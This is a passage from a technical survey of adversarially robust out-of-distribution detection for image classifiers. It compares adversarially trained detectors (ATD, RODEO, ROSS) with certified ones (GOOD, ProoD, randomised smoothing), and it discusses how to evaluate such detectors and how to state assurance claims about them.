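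They then gave the classifier an extra class for OOD images and included 5,000 attacked ImageNet images in its training. The success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on one OOD set also gave some protection against attacks that started from other OOD sets.

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, builds on this approach by generating additional outliers. It has three parts:

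1. A feature extractor f turns an image into a list of features. It comes from a classifier already trained with HAT, so small changes to the image have less effect on its features.
2. A generator G turns random numbers z into artificial feature vectors, and learns to make them resemble those of ID images.
3. A discriminator D takes a feature vector and estimates the probability that it came from an ID image. This probability is the detection score.

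The generator and discriminator train against each other on the objective

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\log\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D(f(x+\delta))\big)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The first term trains the discriminator to accept ID images that PGD has altered to look unfamiliar. The second trains it to reject real outliers, in this case photographs of food, that PGD has altered to look familiar. The third trains it to reject the generator's feature vectors, which need no further attack because the generator already makes them to fool the discriminator. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that attacking these vectors as well made the result worse. The weight α is 0.5.

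The discriminator can't compensate for features that an attacker can change freely. Replacing the HAT feature extractor with an ordinary one reduced the clean AUROC from 94.3% to 70.6%, and the AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs attacked from 69.3% to 2.9%.

A detector trained against attacks on only ID or only OOD images remains vulnerable to attacks on the other kind. ATOM, an earlier defence, trains only against attacks on OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUROC is 72.8% when the OOD images are attacked, close to ATD's 73.9%. When the ID images are attacked, ATOM's AUROC falls to 8.9%, while ATD's is 73.4%.

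ATD also remained robust in further tests. The researchers attacked it with 100 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended detectors and earlier defences, and its AUROC had levelled off by 50 steps. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that usually finds more failures than PGD alone, lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-10 by at most half a point more than PGD did. Images altered to fool the other detectors had little effect on it.

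Its results on individual OOD sets are much less even than the average suggests.

| OOD set, with CIFAR-10 as ID | Detector | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ATD | 98.8% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 90.2% |
| TinyImageNet | ATD | 88.0% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 82.0% | 58.0% | 64.1% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | HAT, OpenMax | 80.5% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 36.8% |

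CIFAR-100 is the closest of these sets to the training data, and it is not one of the eight in the average. ATD beats HAT by more than 20 points on that average when either the ID or the OOD images are attacked, but on CIFAR-100 it leads by only 0.1 points with ID images attacked and 3.5 points with OOD images attacked. HAT trains on no outliers, so ATD's outliers helped little with the new classes most like the known ones. When CIFAR-100 and the training set swap roles, ATD scores 57.5% without attack and about 32% with either the ID or the OOD images attacked.

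### Outliers close to the known classes

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, argue that the training outliers need to be closer to the in-distribution data. When they trained versions of ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise as the outliers instead of TinyImageNet, the detectors became markedly worse at recognising CIFAR-100 images as new classes, especially under attack.

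A one-dimensional version of their mathematical argument shows why. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the new class that appears in use has the same spread but is centred on 4. The attacker can move any input by 0.5. A detector trained on outliers centred on 4 puts its boundary halfway, at 2. The attack moves the new class's centre to 3.5, and the detector accepts the 6.7% of it that falls below the boundary. If the training outliers are centred on 6 instead, the boundary moves to 3. False alarms from attacked ID inputs then fall from 6.7% to 0.6%, but the detector accepts 30.9% of the attacked new class.

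The outliers also need to be varied. If all of them lie on one side of the ID data, a new class centred on −4 falls on the accepted side of the boundary, and the detector accepts almost all of its inputs. In the paper's idealised example, outliers spread evenly in every direction eliminate this error. Real images vary in far more directions than any training set can cover, so an attacker can look for a direction the training set missed.

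RODEO, the method that Mirzaei and colleagues propose, generates outliers in the following steps:

1. A language tool finds words close in meaning to each known class, such as "nail" for "screw". A filter removes words that are too similar.
2. The method adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw", so that some outliers differ in condition instead of class.
3. A diffusion model starts from an ID image and changes it gradually. At each step, CLIP measures how well the picture matches the new description, and the gradient of that measurement guides the next change.
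4. A second filter removes pictures that CLIP still matches to a known class.
5. A classifier learns to separate ID images from the generated outliers, with adversarial training on both. Its probability for the outlier class is the detection score.

Mirzaei and colleagues report that RODEO beats existing methods by up to 50% in AUROC under attack and is competitive without attack. They used strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 steps and AutoAttack. The method requires text labels for the known classes and relies on CLIP to check whether a generated image shows something new.

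Adversarial training on small pixel changes may not help against other kinds of change. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) tested ten strong detectors on OOD images chosen by searching over several kinds of variation. Three of them, GOOD, ACET and CEDA, had been trained to withstand small pixel changes but were considerably vulnerable to affine changes, such as rotating or shifting the image. Some detectors also accepted images because of their colour alone.

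### Median and spread over noisy copies

Adversarial training means building a new network, which takes a lot of compute and is sometimes impossible. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, which works with an existing classifier, as TriScore does. ROSS adds random noise to the input 25 times, scores each noisy copy with an ordinary detector such as MSP, and calculates two numbers.

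The first is the median of the 25 scores, S_med. To move it past a threshold, an attacker must move the scores of at least 13 copies, so a change that works only without the noise will usually fail. The second is the median absolute deviation, σ_med, which is the median distance of the scores from S_med. Stoica and colleagues expect it to be small for ID images, where the network has learned a smooth function, and larger for OOD images.

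The final score rewards stability only if the median is already high enough:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\min(S_{95},S_{\text{med}})+\max(0,\,S_{\text{med}}-S_{95})\cdot\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\Big)$$

S₉₅ is the score that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and λ is usually 0.05. Suppose five noisy copies score 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.50. Their median is 0.92, and the distances from it are 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.42, so σ_med, the median of those distances, is 0.02. The low score of 0.50 has almost no effect. If S₉₅ is 0.80, the final score is 0.80 + 0.12 × 3.5 = 1.22. An image with the same median but a σ_med of 0.10 would get 0.80 + 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.98.

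The stability bonus can't move an image across S₉₅, because an image whose median is below that value gets no bonus and one whose median is above it stays above. With the usual threshold, S₉₅, ROSS therefore accepts the same images as the median alone. The bonus helps only if the threshold is stricter than S₉₅. Stoica and colleagues report that the bonus lowers the average FPR95 on unaltered CIFAR-10 tests from 53.79% to 45.77%. This drop suggests that they used OpenOOD's version of FPR95, which uses the OOD images to set the threshold.

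Stoica and colleagues tested attacks that raise the detector's score and attacks that lower it, because some detectors resist only one kind. PRO changes each input to lower its score before making a decision, which gives some protection against attacks that lower the score but little against attacks that raise it. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. The fDBD detector estimates the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

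| Detector | ID images attacked | OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.89% | 3.76% |
| fDBD | 35.54% | 17.86% |
| PRO with GEN | 55.99% | 10.54% |
| PRO with fDBD | 54.11% | 19.62% |
| ROSS with MSP | 52.29% | 52.65% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 59.10% | 58.81% |

ROSS scores almost 40 points higher than PRO when the OOD images are attacked, and it does about equally well in both directions. But its score of 59% is not far above guessing. At 4/255, ROSS with fDBD scores about 74% in both directions. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, every version of ROSS scores below 45%, which is worse than guessing. For ImageNet, the paper reports results only on unaltered images.

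The noise also worsens detection on unaltered images. With GEN as the base score on CIFAR-10, the AUROC changes with the noise level σ as follows.

| Noise σ | No attack | ID attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 44.82% | 18.94% |
| 0.1 (the default) | 84.72% | 56.85% | 54.32% |
| 0.25 | 58.84% | 55.80% | 50.46% |

At the highest noise level, the attacks make little difference because the detector was already poor without them.

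The main attacks on ROSS targeted the base score of the image without noise. That score is all of MSP but only one component of ROSS, so the attacks were not fully adaptive against ROSS. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* adds an attack that averages gradients over random noisy copies to target ROSS itself. With five copies and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack was weaker than the simpler one, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. Attacks that used only the model's outputs could not reliably fool ROSS within 8/255.

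The researchers attribute the weaker result to randomness in the averaged gradients, and argue that the base score gives a clearer direction at this noise level. That may be right, but as in the TriScore tests, the fully informed attack may only have been poorly tuned, and a better one might lower the AUROC further. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained defences may still be needed against stronger attacks.

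### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

None of the four attack conditions measures accepted errors. To cause one, an attacker has to make the classifier mislabel a known object while keeping the detector's score high, but the attack on ID images lowers that score. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result about accepted errors that limits how much a detector can be expected to help.

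Treat the classifier and detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

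1. Run the original system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first, but x′ is also safe to use, since

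$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

and the system gives the correct label to every image it accepts within ε of x. The new classifier is therefore correct on x̂ in every case.

The classifier is impractical because it has to search about 10²⁹³¹ candidates for a CIFAR image at ε = 8/255, where each of the image's 3,072 values can take up to nine brightness levels. But building it requires no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a breakthrough in robustness would be surprising even from a slow classifier.

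The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Adding a reject option can therefore roughly double the perturbation size a system can withstand, but not much more, unless allowing slower computation makes classifiers more robust.

This reduction can be used to check large claims about detectors. A claim that a system is 90% robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier can be 90% robust at 4/255. The best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at the time. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose reported results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81%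 at 10/255, compared with 59% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 papers had not tested adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. The reduction doesn't prove any particular claim false, but it shows which claims need unusually strong evidence.

The check requires error rates at a fixed threshold. Tramèr adds together the share of unaltered images that the detector rejects, the share of attacked images that it misses and the classifier's ordinary error rate, then subtracts the total from 100% to get a minimum robust accuracy at half the attack distance. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier at that distance had 10%. An AUROC alone gives no useful bound, so the check can't be applied to the AUROC results for ATD and ROSS.

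The reduction covers altered images of known classes, which have a correct label to recover. It sets no limit on detecting new classes. A detector that separates colour photographs from handwritten digits could be very robust without helping to tell cats from dogs. The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 add up to at most ε. Patches are usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels they cover, which doesn't have this property, so Tramèr leaves open whether a similar limit applies to attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign.

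## Detectors with proven bounds: GOOD and ProoD

The evidence that ATD and ROSS resist attack comes from the attacks that researchers tried, and a stronger one could still lower their scores. A certified detector comes with a mathematical bound instead. For an OOD image z, the tester computes a number U(z) that the detector's score can't exceed anywhere within the perturbation budget:

$$S(z+\delta)\le U(z)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

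If U(z) is below the threshold τ, no attack within the budget can get z accepted, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a chimpanzee photograph shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no chimpanzee class. They prove that changing each pixel value by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot raise their classifier's confidence in any class above 22.7%. With ten classes, the confidence in the top class is always at least 10%.

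A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a proven bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search within the same perturbation limit found an altered version that the network labelled a two.

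The same thing happened to published OOD detectors. ATOM's original test results showed almost perfect detection under attack at 8/255. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked the same pretrained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of only 0.01, or about 2.6/255, and its AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell to 14.4%. These detectors are difficult to test partly because they learn to give the same low confidence throughout a region around each outlier. The gradient there can be exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several versions of each image, such as one with reduced contrast, and added an attack that needs no gradients.

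A tester can turn the individual bounds into a guaranteed AUROC by replacing each OOD image's score with U(z) and leaving the ID images unaltered. The true worst case lies between two figures that a tester can calculate:

$$\text{guaranteed AUROC}\;\le\;\text{worst-case AUROC}\;\le\;\text{AUROC under a particular attack}$$

### Interval bound propagation

GOOD and ProoD both compute their bounds by interval bound propagation (IBP). Instead of one value for each pixel, the tester feeds the network a range, with the original value at the centre and ε as the radius. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the centres μ and radii r become

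$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a score is 2a − b, with a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The centre is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, because the worst case moves a and b in opposite directions. The score must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

Most of these networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The tester applies it to both ends of the range, so a range from −0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0 to 0.4. Repeating these steps through every layer gives a range for the output and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

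The range is exact after one linear step but widens with depth, because IBP keeps a separate range for each value and discards the relations between them. Suppose the next layer subtracts a from the score 2a − b. IBP combines a range of 0.5 to 1.1 for the score with one of 0.4 to 0.6 for a and gets −0.1 to 0.7. But the result equals a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. IBP's range is twice as wide because it lets a take one value in the score and a different value in the subtraction.

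This error compounds across layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) studies layers that only rotate their inputs, so a chain of them is equivalent to a single rotation. With n values per layer, IBP multiplies the radius by about √(2n/π) at every layer. For n = 100, that is a factor of 8 after one layer and about 500 after three, although the correct factor after three is still 8. The paper recommends affine arithmetic, which tracks linear relations and is exact for linear layers but takes more computation. It also uses controlled rounding to calculate the bounds, because ordinary computer arithmetic can introduce small errors into a supposed proof.

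IBP gives bounds that are too loose to be useful for most networks trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues found that including the bounds in the training loss can make them tight.

### GOOD

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, is Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method. It uses confidence, or MSP, as the detection score. For every pair of classes k and l, IBP gives an upper bound U_kl on how far logit k can exceed logit l within the budget. These bounds limit the confidence:

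$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}S_{\text{MSP}}(z+\delta)\;\le\;\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-U_{kl}(z)}}$$

The term for l = k is always 1. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. If the logits can differ by 5, the bound is 94%, which is too high to be much use.

GOOD trains the classifier normally on ID images and adds a penalty for large values of U_kl on outliers, which came from a collection of 50 million small photographs. Some outliers showed CIFAR-10 classes despite filtering, so forcing low confidence around them also lowered the network's confidence on the real CIFAR-10 images. The GOOD₈₀ variant therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers in each training batch that are easiest to bound, while GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all outliers.

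The table compares accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network of similar design.

| Training data and method | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with GOOD | New images | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | Clothing | 78% |
| MNIST, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 3% |
| SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | CIFAR-100 | 97% |
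| CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 42% |

The guarantees are strong when the new images look nothing like the training images, such as photographs of objects given to a house-number classifier, but weak for near-OOD images. For example, without an attack, the digit classifier separates letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, even though its training data contained no letters. The best attack lowers this to 53.8%, and the guaranteed lower bound is only 3.3%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between these two values.

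Accuracy hardly changes because GOOD only has to keep confidence low around outliers. A classifier certified on known images has to keep the correct label throughout the neighbourhood of each one, which is much harder. The IBP classifier of Gowal and colleagues reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But GOOD needs a fairly shallow network to keep its bounds tight, which lowers its accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 gets about 95% on CIFAR-10, roughly five points more than GOOD₈₀. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

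### ProoD

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids this cost by splitting the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability p(i|x) that an input is in-distribution, and a classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities p(y|x, i). ProoD combines them as

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)$$

When the discriminator considers an input OOD, every class gets a probability near 1/K. The classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, so a bound on the discriminator is enough to bound the whole system:

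$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\max_y\,p(y\mid z+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}p(i\mid z+\delta)+\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if the discriminator's output can't exceed 0.2 near an image, the final confidence can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28, even if an attack completely fools the classifier. Combining the discriminator with the classifier never changes which class has the highest probability, so the predicted labels stay the same.

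The researchers first train the discriminator, using IBP bounds on the outliers, then freeze it and train the classifier through the combined formula. Before training the classifier, they add a constant Δ to the discriminator's output, because its training treats ID and OOD inputs as equally common and so gives ordinary images too low a probability of being ID. For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which multiplies the odds that an input is ID by e³, or about 20. This weakens the guarantee considerably. In the example above, a discriminator bound of 0.2 becomes 0.83, and the confidence bound rises from 28% to 85%.

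The next table compares the methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and a budget of 0.01. Meinke and colleagues trained all the methods themselves and used the same source of outliers for those that need them. ACET, like ATOM, uses adversarial training on outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
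| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 86.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 87.4% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 87.0% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 48.1% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and nearly all of its detection performance on unaltered images. Its guaranteed AUROC is higher than the AUROC that ATOM and ACET achieved under attack. The bound is tight, since the certificate and the attack together place the worst case between 46.1% and 46.8%. Because this range is below 50%, altered CIFAR-100 images can score as slightly more in-distribution than real CIFAR-10 images.

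ProoD also works on larger images. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet animals into nine types, it has an accuracy of 97.3% and a guaranteed AUROC of 57.5% when the OOD data are flowers, 65.7% for cars and 67.4% for aircraft. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the guaranteed AUROC is only 17.3%.

At a practical threshold, ProoD guarantees almost no protection against altered out-of-distribution images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, and attacks raise this to 99.7%. The certificate guarantees only that the rate can't exceed 99.9%. For house numbers, attacks raise the rate from 9.1% to 100%. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested gave useful bounds on the acceptance rate at this threshold.

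ProoD's second guarantee covers inputs extremely far from the training data. An ordinary ReLU network usually becomes more confident as an image's pixel values are scaled up. ProoD's discriminator has only negative weights in its last layer, which makes the confidence fall towards 1/K instead. But real image files have a fixed brightness range, so this guarantee rarely matters for camera images.

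### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives bounds for networks too deep for IBP. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and records how often each class wins. Two similar images produce heavily overlapping sets of noisy copies, so these shares can't differ much between them. If the leading class wins a share p of the copies, then by the formula in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), no class can win more than

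$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

after any change of total length r, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.3, σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06, the limit is 49%.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to OOD detection in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their system, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model to ProoD to remove noise from the image before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) had already used this step to improve certified classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DISTRO raised the AUROC under attack, averaged over several OOD sets, from ProoD's 64.2% to 83.2% at a budget of 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC stayed at about 59.5% because it still comes from ProoD's discriminator. Some of the gain under attack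 may reflect a weaker attack, since Franco and colleagues note that the diffusion model's randomness makes standard attacks less effective.

They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% from smoothing, compared with 52.4% for ProoD, but the 89.0% figure doesn't bound the worst case. Their theorem applies only when the smoothed confidence is above 50%, and they give every other image a score of zero. An OOD image without a certificate therefore counts as safely detected. The size of the certified neighbourhood also varies from image to image, and any size above zero counts. The formula above avoids both problems because it works for any p and a fixed r.

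Smoothing measures a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 0.01 gives a length of 0.55. With σ = 0.12, the formula then allows a confidence above 99.9%, even if the noisy copies were spread evenly over ten classes. A smoothing certificate can therefore be sound and still give no protection against the usual per-pixel attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the same warning about its own certificates for network traffic.

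The guarantee is also probabilistic and applies only to the smoothed system. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. A car processing ten frames a second this way would have to run its network 100,000 times a second.

*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) certifies a different kind of detector, one that finds anomalies in time series. It uses smoothing and measures changes by dynamic time warping, which can stretch one series in time to match another.

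### Inputs outside the certified neighbourhoods

Each bound covers the neighbourhood of one OOD image that a tester already has. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that their guarantees apply to individual images, not whole distributions. The guarantees remained useful on several datasets not used in training, but this experimental result doesn't prove anything about the next new object. Computing a bound for each frame in the car's monitor wouldn't solve the problem, because the monitor receives only the altered image. If that image already looks familiar to the detector, a bound on its neighbours won't correct the mistake.

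An adversary who selects images can avoid the bounds. Meinke and colleagues considered measuring the worst case over all OOD images, but rejected this because a single image with high confidence would bring the AUROC close to zero. An attacker needs only one such image, and since ProoD accepts 48% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images, would expect to find one in about two tries. The photographs in ImageNet-A show known classes, so bounds around OOD images don't apply to them.

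The guarantee also does not cover large physical changes, such as a sticker or a different camera angle. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

Neither GOOD nor ProoD certifies the neighbourhood of ID images, so small changes to known objects remain a threat. In Franco and colleagues' tests, changes of up to 2/255 reduced ProoD's classification accuracy from 95.5% to 2.7%. Meinke and colleagues combined their discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier that keeps 58.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. With this classifier, accuracy on unmodified images was 87.4%, and the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 for changes of up to 0.01 fell to 14.3%.

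### The objection from adversarial training

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that certified defences can't compete with adversarially trained ones at the common budget of 8/255, and the results on CIFAR-10 support them. At that budget, with CIFAR-100 as the attacked OOD data, ProoD has an AUROC of 41.0% under attack and a guarantee of 39.2%, while their own ATD has an AUROC of 64.1% under attack. A loose bound can't explain ProoD's low score, because the attack lowered its AUROC almost to the guarantee. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProoD, which was trained for a budget of 0.01, whereas ATD was trained for 8/255. The objection is also less convincing for far-OOD images, since GOOD's guarantee of 97% for the house-number classifier holds at 0.03, or 7.7/255.

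However, only the certified figure is guaranteed to hold against better attacks. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes this point about empirical defences in general, and ATOM's collapse is an example among OOD detectors. ATD has withstood stronger tests than ATOM did, including AutoAttack, so it may well be the better detector in practice. Its 64.1% is still only an upper limit on its worst-case performance, and nobody has proved a lower limit.

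## What an evaluation must contain to support an assurance claim

An assurance claim is a bounded statement about a system, together with the evidence for it. For example, a manufacturer could claim that an adversary who covers up to a tenth of a traffic sign with stickers can make its car act on a wrong label at no more than 5% of signs. Testers could disprove this by finding a higher rate. "The detector is robust" is too vague to count, because no test result could contradict it. ATD's AUROC of 64.1% under attack could be part of the evidence for a claim, but it does not give the failure rate at the threshold in use.

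A claim also has to identify the trained network and its monitor, the conditions of use, the level of statistical confidence and the adversary, which is usually the hardest of these to specify.

### Declaring the adversary

Gilmer and colleagues recommend stating the attacker's goal and knowledge, and which inputs the attacker can submit. They distinguish five ranges of possible inputs.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
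|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | The researchers found no compelling real case |
| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to people nearby | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
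| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that checks faces |

A pixel budget comes closest to the first row. Gilmer and colleagues also show that resistance within a budget may not carry over to the other rows. They tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it within its budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only background pixels away from the digit's strokes, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no access to the model, caused an error after a median of six tries.

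A test with a pixel budget can still rule out an assurance claim. A monitor that fails at 8/255 will also fail against an attacker who can change pixels freely, because that attacker can make the same small changes. Passing at 8/255 is much weaker evidence, because the test covers only small changes. Neither result transfers directly to an attacker who puts stickers on a sign, who can make large changes to part of it but can't adjust every pixel by a chosen amount.

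If the budget is too large, the test may not separate good systems from bad ones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image, and 61 object detectors. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 made almost all the segmentation models fail completely, so the results could not show which models were more reliable. Testers can avoid this by measuring failure rates at several budgets.

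### Four levels of attack

Lorenz and colleagues propose a roadmap with four levels for testing detectors and turning them into defences:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. One-step FGSM is not enough.
2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to other networks and more realistic data, such as ImageNet-1K.
3. Develop a countermeasure to the attacks, bearing in mind that attackers have often broken new defences quickly.
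4. Test the result against adaptive attacks, or against OOD images altered to look in-distribution.

They don't require every level, but they encourage researchers to carry out at least level 1 for any new detector, whatever its main purpose.

The levels describe kinds of test, so a system can be tested at a level and fail. TriScore, for example, failed a level 4 test, an adaptive attack. The roadmap also sets no acceptable error rate and includes no unaltered images that an attacker has selected. It can help a designer plan tests, but saying that a system was "tested at level 4" is not an assurance claim.

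Lorenz and colleagues included level 4 for completeness and do not consider resistance to adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. Many detectors are used where there is no adversary, such as spotting new species on a wildlife camera. They also observe that detectors tend to do well on either natural or attacked images, but rarely on both, so a designer who concentrates on attacks may get a worse detector for ordinary use. Gursoy and Mansard likewise treat resistance to adaptive attacks as outside TriScore's scope.

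This is reasonable as long as the claim has the same scope. A manufacturer that puts such a detector in a product people have a reason to attack has no evidence of how the detector performs against an attacker who knows it, and needs an adaptive test to get that evidence.

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests choosing a model by approximating the conditions of its actual use, including how often an attacker is present. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, and a detector succeeds at rate a without an attack and at rate r under attack, its overall success rate is

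$$(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

Suppose one detector catches 90% of new objects normally and none under attack, while another catches 80% normally and 50% under attack. The second catches more overall if attackers supply more than one-sixth of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which a classifier called ALP is a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

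This calculation does not account for the possibility that q depends on the detector. If a published attack works every time, more people may try it. The formula also counts all failures equally, although an attacker may attack when a failure would do the most harm.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness unless testers can show that the attack was a good one. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested by their designers with adaptive attacks. The researchers got around all 13 using well-known techniques, and reduced each defence's accuracy substantially below what its designers had reported.

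In one of these defences, each class has its own adversarially trained detector. If the classifier labels an image "cat", only the cat detector can reject it. The designers' attack first changed the label and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for the wrong classes in general, which wasted much of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, changed the label to that class and raised only that detector's score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and adding random restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, which is one reason they think their estimate is close to the truth.

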